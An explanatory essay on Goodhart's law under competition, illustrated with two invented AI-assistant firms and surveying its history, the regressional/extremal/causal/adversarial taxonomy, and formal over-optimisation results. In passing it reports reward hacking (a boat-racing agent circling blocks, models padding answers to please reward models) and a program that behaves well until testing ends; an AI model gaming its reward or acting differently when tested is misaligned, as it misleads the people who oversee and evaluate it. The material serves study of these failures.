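# Goodhart's law under competition: how the pressure to raise a number can work against what people value

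## Proxies, targets and the pressure to make a number rise

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people try to raise it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975, though most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A common example is teachers drilling pupils on the exam. The law matters most where rivals compete on the measure, because a school or firm that stops trying to raise the number may lose pupils or funding to one that keeps trying.

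The *goal* of an activity is what people want from it, which is usually hard to measure in full. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. For example, an exam mark is a proxy for what a pupil has learned. "Measure" and "metric" mean the same thing as "proxy" here.

Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, each sell an AI assistant. Investors cannot see how much good either assistant does, so they judge both firms by weekly active users, the number of different people who open the product at least once in a week. The goal is useful help, and the user count is at first a decent proxy for it because people tend to come back to an assistant that helped them. Each firm has 10 million weekly users, 8 million of whom get something they value from the assistant.

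Alder then starts sending reminders to people's phones and makes its assistant open automatically whenever someone begins an email. Its weekly users rise to 12 million, but the number who get something they value stays at 8 million. Birch spends the same months making its answers more accurate. It reaches 10.2 million weekly users, of whom 8.6 million get something they value. Birch has improved by 7.5% on the goal and Alder has not improved, but on the chart that investors look at, Alder has grown by 20% and Birch by 2%.

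The link between proxy and goal weakened at Alder because somebody was optimising the proxy, which is called a *Goodhart effect*. The share of Alder's weekly users who find the assistant worthwhile has fallen from four in five to two in three. An investor who still applies the old share to the weekly user count will overestimate the number of satisfied users by 1.6 million.

*Optimisation pressure* means how hard and how widely a person, firm or algorithm searches for ways to raise the proxy. An executive who glances at the user count once a quarter applies very little, while a team that tests hundreds of small changes a week and keeps whichever ones raise the count applies a great deal. Such a team will probably find something like the self-opening assistant eventually, even if nobody on it meant to mislead an investor.

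### Why people rely on proxies

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, explains why people mostly can't measure the goal itself, though that would be simpler. Decisions require a ranking, and a ranking requires a single scale. An investor with one sum of money to place has to rank the assistants Alder and Birch, and a long, fair description of both doesn't settle which should come first. Resources are also limited, since a test can hold only so many questions and a journal can call on only so many reviewers.

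Another problem is that people can have to choose before the outcome they care about is known. A journal editor would like to know, before accepting a study, whether other scientists will get the same result when they repeat it, but that information does not exist yet. The investors also have to make their choice years before anyone can tell whether a student who leaned on an assistant for every essay ever learned to write.

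Braganza gives examples of goals and the proxies people use for them. In science, the goal is true and relevant research, and the proxy is the number of publications. In medicine, the goal is healthy patients, and hospitals count patient numbers and profits. The usual justification for markets is that they make people better off, and people track income, profit and GDP. Braganza argues that the ways proxies go wrong deserve study because people often have no alternative to using them, and he does not conclude that anyone should abolish them.

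In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists two uses for a metric: measuring a system and motivating the people in it. Much of the trouble comes from using one number for both. If investors had watched the weekly user counts without ever moving money because of them, Alder would have had less reason to send the reminders.

### Where the law comes from

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had published the general idea by 1969, when he urged governments in *Reforms as Experiments* to test social programmes the way scientists test treatments. He worried that officials would then tend to make "the indicators themselves the goal of social action" and change the figures instead of fixing the problems. One of his cases was the Chicago police, where reported petty thefts rose sharply when Orlando Wilson reorganised the force. Wilson had predicted this, because officers had not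 been recording many complaints and his reforms included changes to record-keeping.

Campbell stated the idea in full in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He argued that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now called Campbell's law. His clearest example is a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. This corrupted the indicator, because the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and it also made the lessons worse. Campbell thought the same tests could be good indicators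 under ordinary teaching. He also admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal".

Goodhart came at it from statistics. In 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, and the limits went in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the wider count that takes in interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, a memoir, puts much of this down to competition between banks. They fought for market share by raising the interest they paid on large deposits, to the point where some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. Broad money swelled far faster than incomes. (Critics at the time blamed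 lax monetary policy.)

Goodhart was intrigued that relationships of this sort broke down in most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a joke for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. As Central Banking quotes the paper, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. On this reading, the original remark has less to do with cheating than most later uses of it.

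The remark came before Britain's published monetary targets, though people sometimes take it for a verdict on them. The government announced the first one in July 1976, according to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson 2010), which draws on Hotson's time as a junior economist in Goodhart's part of the Bank. *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the period, traces looser targets back to the late 1960s, some of them known only to a few politicians and officials. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its economic strategy. The Bank, including Goodhart, had warned that the link between broad money and incomes would not be reliable enough to support this.

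The target ran into trouble within months. Since the 1970s the authorities had on and off limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, and banks had learned to avoid the limit by routing business outside the official count. When the government removed the limit in the summer of 1980, that business came back into the count, and broad money grew by nearly 5% in a month, more than double what the Bank had forecast. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s, but no surge in incomes followed, and inflation fell at about the rate the government wanted. Ministers had already cut interest rates in July 1980, while broad money was still above its target range. They later watched several measures at once, and in 1987 they stopped publishing a target for broad money and instead guided policy by the exchange rate with the Deutschmark. The Bank of Canada had similar problems and also moved away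 from monetary aggregates.

Britain's monetary targets are a messier example of Goodhart's law than their reputation suggests. Banks had kept some business out of the count, which is a plain Goodhart effect. But the relationship between money and incomes also changed for other reasons, and Hotson insists that British officials never based the targets on an equation for money and wanted them as a way to restrain public spending.

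Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which business schools still assign. The paper, which he updated in 1995, is mostly a collection of cases. In the best of them, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid them too little but not when it paid too much. A clerk who could not tell which of two operations a surgeon had performed could have written to ask, but that took time, and the company also tracked the share of claims settled within two days. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

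Kerr blamed such arrangements partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and partly on some work being easier to see than other work. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two conflicting goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. This objection is fair for some of Kerr's cases but weak for the insurance company, which gained nothing from overpaying claims.

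The widely quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who was writing in *'Improving ratings'* about the growing national audit of teaching, research and administration in British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and had called this Goodhart's law. By then, a remark about monetary statistics had become a general rule about targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that people have used the term so broadly that it may have become ambiguous.

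They also say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", which is mildly disputed. The 1969 passage predates Goodhart, but it is only a brief warning, and the full statement of Campbell's law was not published until December 1976. Campbell himself pointed to older work, including Ridgway's 1956 essay on the harm that performance measures do and writing on Soviet factories from the same decade. Judging by the dates, Campbell has the better claim to the general idea and Goodhart to the narrower statistical one.

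### "Line go up"

"Line go up" is deliberately ungrammatical internet slang for the attitude that only a rising chart matters. The "line go up" incentive is the reward for making a visible number rise, regardless of what that number still measures. The reward may come from investors, as it does for Alder, from customers who pick the most popular product, or just from the example of a rival whose chart looks better.

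It is unclear where the phrase started. The origin of the related phrase "number go up" is slightly better documented. Gerard (2019), in *the origin of number go up in bitcoin culture*, writes that people had long said it wherever Goodhart's law applied. The earliest use about cryptocurrency that he could find was on the SomethingAwful forums, where the number was the price of bitcoin.

### Imperfect, optimised, contested

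Discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a proxy is imperfect, that optimising it makes it a worse proxy, and that competition forces people to optimise it.

Nearly every proxy is imperfect, but an imperfect number can stay useful for decades if nobody has much reason to influence it. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting returns, although the census had far fewer safeguards against fraud. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had decided very little until recently.

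Manheim and Garrabrant count four distinct ways that optimising a proxy can weaken it, and this can happen without competition. The usual evidence comes from Soviet nail factories, which had no rivals threatening to take their customers. When planners judged a factory by the weight of its output, it had reason to make the largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of nails, it had reason to make the smallest.

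The claim about competition goes further, because it also applies to people who know the proxy is flawed. Birch's managers may know that reminders help nobody. But if investors keep moving their money to Alder, Birch must either copy the reminders or shrink, and either way more people end up with an assistant built to raise a count. Braganza argues that any proxy that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors. British universities look much like this nearly thirty years after Strathern wrote. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who manage their publication lists and tune their teaching indicators, some simply to survive, and managers who do similar things because their institutions compete.

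This outcome is not automatic. If enough of Alder's customers got tired of the reminders and switched, competition would favour Birch. How often each outcome occurs is a question of fact. The rest of the discussion focuses on competition, which is also the hardest of the three problems to address. A better measure helps with an imperfect proxy, and attaching less money to the number reduces the pressure on it. But Birch cannot make Alder's investors do either, and if Birch alone ignores the user count, it looks like it is losing.

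## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed that at least four mechanisms lie behind Goodhart's law, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim then helped him turn the list into a paper, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2018). Researchers still use the four names, for example in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). Telling the mechanisms apart is useful because a fix for one may do nothing for another. For example, better statistics can correct for a lucky trial but won't help much against a firm that rigs the trial.

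Manheim and Garrabrant call anyone who uses a measure to steer something a "regulator". The regulator can't see the goal, so it accepts only options that score above some threshold on the proxy. In the regressional and extremal variants, it only chooses between options that already exist. In the causal variant it changes something in the world, and in the adversarial variant another party with its own aims gets involved. Alder, one of the two invented makers of AI assistants, is the regulator below until other parties come in.

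### Regressional: the best score is partly luck

Alder has a long list of possible changes to its assistant and wants to launch the one that helps users most. It tests each change on a small group of users and gives it a score U = V + X, where V is the real improvement and X is noise, such as the luck of which users ended up in the group. The noise averages zero across all the changes. But the change with the highest score probably had good luck as well as merit, and the luck doesn't carry over when Alder launches it to everyone.

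Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Because the score U is the sum of V and X, and both have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average. The expected value of V, given U = u, is therefore u/2, so a change that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule for noise of this kind, which is to multiply the score by V's share of the total variance, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Smaller trials would be noisier. If the variance of the noise were 4, that share would be 1/5, so the expected V would fall to u/5 and a change that scores 4 would be worth only 0.8.

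A longer list of changes widens the gap between the top scorer's score and its worth. With noise of variance 1, the best of 10 changes scores about 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The gap doubles, but so does the real improvement. Alder should still launch the top scorer. Arbital's online explainer *Goodhart's Curse* credits this point to Garrabrant.

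This advice fails if some scores are much noisier than others. Arbital gives the example of five options that are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by about $2, and five that each lose $20, with estimates typically off by about $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing option about nine times in ten, because only a very unreliable estimate can come out very high.

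The standard remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before comparing them, and to shrink the noisier scores more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a case where this almost always recovers the true value. The true values cluster around zero with a variance of 1, and every measurement is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1. But the correction is only as good as the assumptions about the noise, and in many real problems nobody can do the calculation.

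Garrabrant's simpler suggestion is to use a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. If Alder repeats the trial of its winning change on new users, the second score will average 2, the change's true value. This gives Alder an unbiased estimate but doesn't remove the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable for any inexact measure.

### Extremal: outside the range that anyone has observed

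Suppose Alder uses the minutes a person spends with the assistant each day, m, as a proxy for how much good it does them. The real value, in invented units, is V = 2m − m²/40. Alder's current users spend between 0 and 20 minutes a day. Over that range, value rises almost linearly with minutes, and the correlation is above 0.99 if users are spread evenly. An analyst at Alder fits a straight line to these users and extends it beyond 20 minutes.

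| Minutes a day | Real value | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 | 17 |
| 20 | 30 | 32 |
| 40 | 40 | 62 |
| 60 | 30 | 92 |
| 80 | 0 | 122 |
| 100 | −50 | 152 |

Real value peaks at 40 minutes a day. Every extra minute after that does harm, and a person who spends 80 minutes a day gets no net benefit from the assistant. The analyst had plenty of data and made no arithmetical error, but the forecast keeps rising past 40 minutes because all the data came from people who used the assistant lightly.

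Manheim and Garrabrant call this form *model insufficiency*. The term m²/40 is small for light users, so a simple model can leave it out and still fit well, but optimisation then moves users to where the term dominates. They distinguish this from a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. At Alder, a change in regime might happen if people who use the assistant for more than an hour a day stop checking its answers. Even a perfect model of the lighter users would not predict this.

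*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) includes a well-known AI failure in this category. In a boat-racing game, the programmers rewarded an AI system for hitting blocks along the track, expecting this to keep it on course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

Extremal failure is more dangerous than the regressional kind. Luck in Alder's trials made the winning change look better than it was, but a higher score still meant a better change on average. On the curve above, more minutes can mean less value. A cautious test may also give no warning, because it stays in the range where the proxy works. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the frequency of very large errors determines whether hard optimisation is merely useless or harmful.

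Garrabrant advises picking an option that scores well but is not extreme enough to be unfamiliar. One way to make this precise is *quantilisation*, which Demski and Garrabrant explain. Alder starts with a set of designs it trusts, meaning that the proxy's average error on them is at most c. It keeps the best-scoring fraction f and picks one of those at random. In the worst case, all of the error is in the designs it kept, so the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.5, this limit is 5 when Alder picks from the top 10% and 50 when it picks from the top 1%.

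This works even if nobody knows which designs are bad. But it requires a trusted set and a value for c, and it is not obvious where they would come from. A smaller f will also seem to improve results, possibly until a sudden failure, so a firm that is losing ground to a rival will be tempted to lower it.

### Causal: raising the measure by another route

Alder gets more five-star ratings in weeks when its assistant is working well. Each week, about one in 20 satisfied users leaves such a rating unprompted, so its 8 million satisfied users produce 400,000. Alder then adds a pop-up that asks for five stars whenever someone seems pleased with an answer, and one in ten satisfied users now leaves a five-star rating. The weekly total doubles to 800,000, although the number of satisfied users hasn't changed. Multiplying the total by 20 used to give the number of satisfied users, but it now gives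 16 million, which is more than the 12 million users Alder has.

The ratings once tracked help because people left them after the assistant had helped. The pop-up produces ratings without helping anyone. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways of doing this. In an *intermediary intervention*, the regulator changes a step between the goal and the measure, as the pop-up changes the step between being pleased and leaving a rating. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes the figure directly, like a teacher who alters the marks. In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator changes something that affects both the goal and the measure. For example, two tests may agree about which pupils are strong partly because both reward good exam technique. If a teacher drills the whole class in technique,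 the pupils will differ less in it, and the two tests will probably agree less. The pupils may be no worse off, but further drilling will achieve less and less.

This can happen even if the regulator misunderstands nothing. For example, if someone chooses windmill sites from wind readings and builds enough windmills, the windmills will slow the wind and the old readings will no longer apply.

Garrabrant recommended checking that the proxy causes the goal before pushing on the proxy. He also noted that causal failure disappears if the regulator only chooses between options and leaves the measure alone. Alder could still use ratings to compare two versions of its assistant, provided that both had the same pop-up. Manheim thought the advice about checking was too optimistic. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), he argues that even randomised trials don't reveal causes well unless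 they cover every combination of factors, and ten features that Alder could turn on or off make 1,024 combinations. Some mistakes also take a long time to show, and he gives the example of people who killed birds for eating crops, overlooking that the birds also ate the pests.

### Adversarial: other people use the measure for their own ends

Manheim and Garrabrant class the failure as causal when a teacher alters marks that only the teacher relies on, but as adversarial when a school uses those marks to judge the teacher, because the person who breaks the measure is then no longer the person who relies on it. Alder's phone reminders are also adversarial, because Alder wants its investors' money whether or not its assistant is the more helpful one. According to Demski and Garrabrant, people usually have this variant in mind when they talk about Goodhart's law.

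In *adversarial misalignment*, one of the paper's two main cases, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and prepares for it. In the paper's model of this, named after Campbell's law, the regulator's measure is its goal plus X. For Alder's investors, X is the part of the user count that is unrelated to help. Alder has its own aim, say advertising income, so it looks for designs in which both X and advertising income are high, such as an assistant that opens by itself and shows an advertisement each time. When the investors then put their money into the firm with the higher count, they unknowingly choose more advertisements too. Alder is interested in X only because the investors are going to choose between firms by user count.

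*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets. Some grids set prices with a program that follows known rules, so an owner of power plants or lines can schedule maintenance at times that move the price in its favour. Enron, the American energy company, did this legally.

In a *cobra effect*, the regulator pays the agent for a higher score. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a normal cobra effect when the agent raises the measure in a way the regulator had not considered. They also describe a non-causal kind, in which the agent doesn't try to fool anyone. If investors paid Alder's managers for each weekly user, the managers could test 1,000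 harmless changes and launch whichever got the highest count. Much of what the investors paid for would then be luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant are least confident about remedies for adversarial failure. Garrabrant wrote that people understand very little about how to avoid it. He suggested keeping the measure secret, which he thought might work on employees but probably not on an AI system much more intelligent than people. Manheim also suggests choosing the measure at random or after the fact, though this is somewhat less fair.

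### Answer length: one case with several mechanisms

The mechanisms often occur together. Developers of AI assistants commonly score a model's answers during training with a reward model, which is another model trained to predict human approval. In 2022 Gao and colleagues studied this practice at OpenAI, using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller ones trained to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the score the large model gave those answers rose at first and then fell.

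They used answer length to illustrate how a proxy can fail. Suppose longer answers are usually better in the data the reward model learns from, so it scores longer answers higher. Past some point, extra length stops helping, and the failure is extremal. It may also be that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A model that pads its answers then adds length without adding information, which is a causal failure. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

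Some regressional failure was probably present too, but it can't explain the whole result, because with the well-behaved noise in Alder's trials, more optimisation would never have lowered the large model's score. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failure for the decline. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their findings might not hold for models that could. Separating the kinds of failure is partly a matter of judgement, because they expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data.

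The breakdown that prompted Goodhart's remark also combined two variants. The Bank of England itself lifted the limits on lending, so that part was causal. The banks' bidding for deposits is closer to the adversarial variant, though the banks wanted customers and had no particular wish to mislead the Bank.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Whether regressional failure belongs on this list is debatable. Alder's highest trial scores are as good a guide as the middling ones, since a score of 2 is worth 1 and a score of 4 is worth 2. The measure was imperfect before anyone used it, and using it has not made it worse, so neither Strathern's wording of the law nor Goodhart's own seems to fit. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a 2019 blog post, objects on these grounds and suggests keeping the term "Goodhart's law" for failures that go beyond the error expected from any imperfect measure.

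The objection is a good one, but choosing by score does favour changes whose scores are too high. Alder's scores are right on average across all the changes it tried, but too high by 2 on average among those that scored 4. Score and worth are also less correlated among the highest-scoring changes. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 across all changes and about 0.30 within the top 1%. (According to the post, correlations do shrink in this way, but this is probably not what Garrabrant meant.) Regressional failure is probably best seen as a real but mild effect of selection, which can't by itself explain why people would end up worse off.

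The same post criticises the "adversarial" category for being much broader than the others and for referring to agents, while the regressional and extremal definitions are statistical. Krakovna and Kumar matched the other variants to known problems in AI design but were unsure where to put the adversarial one, since an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) resolves this by separating the mechanisms from how they arise. An adversary can deliberately set off the same mechanism that an honest attempt to raise the proxy can set off by accident.

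Manheim has conceded much of this. In September 2018, in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he called the paper's treatment of the adversarial case incomplete and replaced it with five kinds of failure between agents. When the blog post appeared the following year, he replied that he and Garrabrant had always said the category needed more work. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. He thus more or less accepts that "adversarial" describes who causes a failure rather than how it works. On the regressional variant, he mainly referred his critic to the paper and his later posts.

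Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, replaces the four variants with three kinds of mistake, which concern what causes what, the shape of the relationship, and the randomness in it. Mateusz holds that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmills seem to contradict this, since the builder may understand the wind perfectly. The disagreement may be mostly about words, because a builder who foresees the effect won't choose a bad site, even though the old readings will have stopped being a good guide.

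### Which failures need a competitor

Alder could suffer regressional, extremal and causal failures even if Birch did not exist. Adversarial failure needs a second party with different aims, but it doesn't need a rival, so it can happen with just one firm and one investor. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that even the second party may be unnecessary at the start, because a search through enough possibilities can find a plan that acts like an adversary, such as a program that behaves well until testing is over.

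They also say that as optimisation gets more powerful, regressional failure tends to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. A firm that has corrected for luck in its trials may therefore have dealt with only the easiest problem. Competition presumably moves firms through this sequence faster because it gives them a reason to optimise harder.

Some failures need several optimisers. Manheim's list of five includes *coordination failure*, as when Alder and Birch spend money competing for the same users instead of improving their answers. It also includes giving others false or selected evidence, such as by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from writing reviews. An opponent can also exploit gaps in a victim's understanding of the world, or take control of the system that sets the victim's goal.

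The remaining failure, *accidental steering*, requires no bad intentions. Several agents each push a system a little, and together push it past a point none would have reached alone. Manheim's examples include overfishing, where each group sees only its local stock, and two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

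The curve for daily minutes shows how this could happen to the two firms. Suppose it applies to all the time a person spends with AI assistants, and that Alder and Birch each persuade the same person to spend 30 minutes a day. Using only one assistant would give that person a value of 37.5, with use still below the peak at 40 minutes. Using both for a total of 60 minutes lowers the value to 30, and adding a third firm's assistant for another 30 minutes would lower it to −22.5. Each firm's own data show a moderate user who should be doing well. The person would be best off if Alder and Birch cut their combined time by 20 minutes, but a firm that did this alone would report less use while its rival's figures stayed the same.

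## When further optimisation makes things worse

*Over-optimisation* is the stage at which raising the proxy further lowers the goal. Optimisation has reached this stage when a person spends 60 minutes a day with two assistants but would be better off spending 40. Alder's launch of the luckiest of 1,000 changes is not over-optimisation, because Alder still gains something, though less than it estimates. Effort spent on the proxy is at worst wasted before this stage and harmful after it. "Harm" can mean that people end up worse off than at the best point along the way, or worse off than if nobody had optimised at all. The second claim is much stronger and needs stronger assumptions.

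### What the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine told to raise a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum. They prove that if the machine settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum.

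To prove this by contradiction, suppose the machine has maximised the proxy while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly frees some resources and doesn't affect the proxy. The machine can use those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which raises the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the total of all four features rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly. Optimising any other pair eventually led to a loss too. If no feature can go below zero, the best total is 20, with each feature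 at 5. Optimising the sum of only two features ends with those two at about 7.1, the others at zero and a total of 14.1.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a smaller example. Its two features are happiness and beauty, but they could equally be the convenience of Alder's assistant, x, which brings in users, and its accuracy, y, which investors can't see. The true value is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither feature can go below zero, and Alder can build any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the unit before.

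Both features count equally and cost the same, so the best combination has equal amounts of each. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the true value is about 6.64. To maximise x alone, Alder has to let y fall to 0. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

Suppose Alder starts at (3, 3) and cuts accuracy only when it has no other way to pay for convenience:

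| Convenience (x) | Accuracy (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up spare budget and is a real improvement. After that, Alder gives up more and more accuracy for each unit of convenience it gains, and in the last step it gives up a full unit of accuracy for 0.08 of convenience. An investor who sees only x sees an improvement in every row.

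If Alder had started at (2, 2), worth 4, ending at the same point would have been a gain of 0.25. But it would have passed through (4, 2), worth 6, on the way, and then lost most of what it had gained.

Driving a feature to its minimum can be the best choice. In another of Neth's examples, a unit of either feature always takes the same amount of resources, x + y can be at most 5, and a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. Someone who tracks only y will end at (0, 5), which is also the best combination. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the harm to diminishing returns, where each further unit of a feature adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

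### When the end is worse than the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a general condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually does harm. Neth calls their condition *Compactness*. It concerns the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least a given amount, ignoring the features' minimums. Compactness requires that moving far enough in any one direction always leads out of this set, because the state either exceeds the resource limit or becomes worth too little. If this is true for every amount, optimising any incomplete proxy will push the true value down to any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

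Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso. Alder's example satisfies Compactness, yet Alder ends up slightly better off if it starts at (2, 2), because accuracy can't fall below zero. (If it could fall to −10, the end point would be worth about −5.7.) He also objects that Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. He maps x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 that ranks every state in the same order. The best point is still (3.32, 3.32) and optimising the proxy still leads to the corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

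He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Minimal Balance holds wherever Alder starts. Actual Balance fails at (2, 2) but holds at (3, 3), where the present assistant is worth 6 and the best one with no accuracy is worth 4.25.

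Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that counts publications. Publishing more papers may be worth a slight loss in their significance, but if significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

He also defines the loss relative to the best state, which is 2.40 for Alder, and the loss relative to the start, which is 1.75 from (3, 3). If Alder could measure and maximise the true value directly, doing so would be worthwhile at any cost below 2.40.

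Actual Balance is easier to accept than Compactness, but it also comes closer to assuming the conclusion. Most people would agree that an assistant with no accuracy is worse than the one they have. The claim that optimisation will remove all the accuracy is more doubtful, because customers may leave long before that, and the model does not include customers or rivals.

### Rare, very large errors

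In the model above, the proxy measures some features perfectly and others not at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead study a proxy with random error, like the scores in Alder's trials. They keep only the highest-scoring options and ask whether score and goal remain correlated within that group as it shrinks. The correlation disappears under a *weak* Goodhart's law, making further selection useless, and turns negative under a *strong* one, making further selection harmful. If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

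A normal distribution has a light tail. For a heavy tail, suppose errors are always at least 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x³.

| How rare the error is | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | above 3.1 | above 10 |
| 1 in a million | above 4.8 | above 100 |
| 1 in a billion | above 6.0 | above 1,000 |

Suppose that the true values of Alder's possible changes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a change's score is its true value plus the error. With normal errors, a change worth 1 needs an error above 4 to score more than 5, while a worthless change needs an error above 5. The change worth 1 is about 110 times as likely to score that high, so a score above 5 is good evidence that a change is valuable. With heavy-tailed errors, a change worth 1 needs an error above 99 to score more than 100, while a worthless change needs an error above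 100. The change worth 1 is only 3% more likely to score that high, so a score above 100 means that the error was huge but is almost no evidence that the change is valuable.

With the heavy-tailed errors, Alder's results look like this:

| Alder keeps changes that score above | Share of changes kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| (keeps all) | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.56 |
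| 100 | about 1 in a million | 0.50 |

Alder does best by keeping roughly the top two-fifths of the changes and choosing among them at random. If it is much more selective, the scores keep improving but the average value falls back to where it began. That is worse than stopping earlier, but it can't be worse than picking a change at random as long as the errors are independent of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of this for several combinations of goal and error. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but lighter than a power law like 1/x³, the average goal rises to a plateau. If the error instead follows a power law, the average goal rises, then falls sharply back to its starting value. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal does,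 the top scores are an excellent guide to it.

They also give a rough limit on how selective to be when the errors follow a power law. If the goal and the measure have a correlation of 0.9, picking anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures in ordinary use come close to that.

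### Errors that go with bad options

The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is convenient but often false. For example, a reminder that brings people back to Alder's assistant without helping them raises the error and may also lower the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. In this case, selecting harder on the measure drives the expected goal down without limit.

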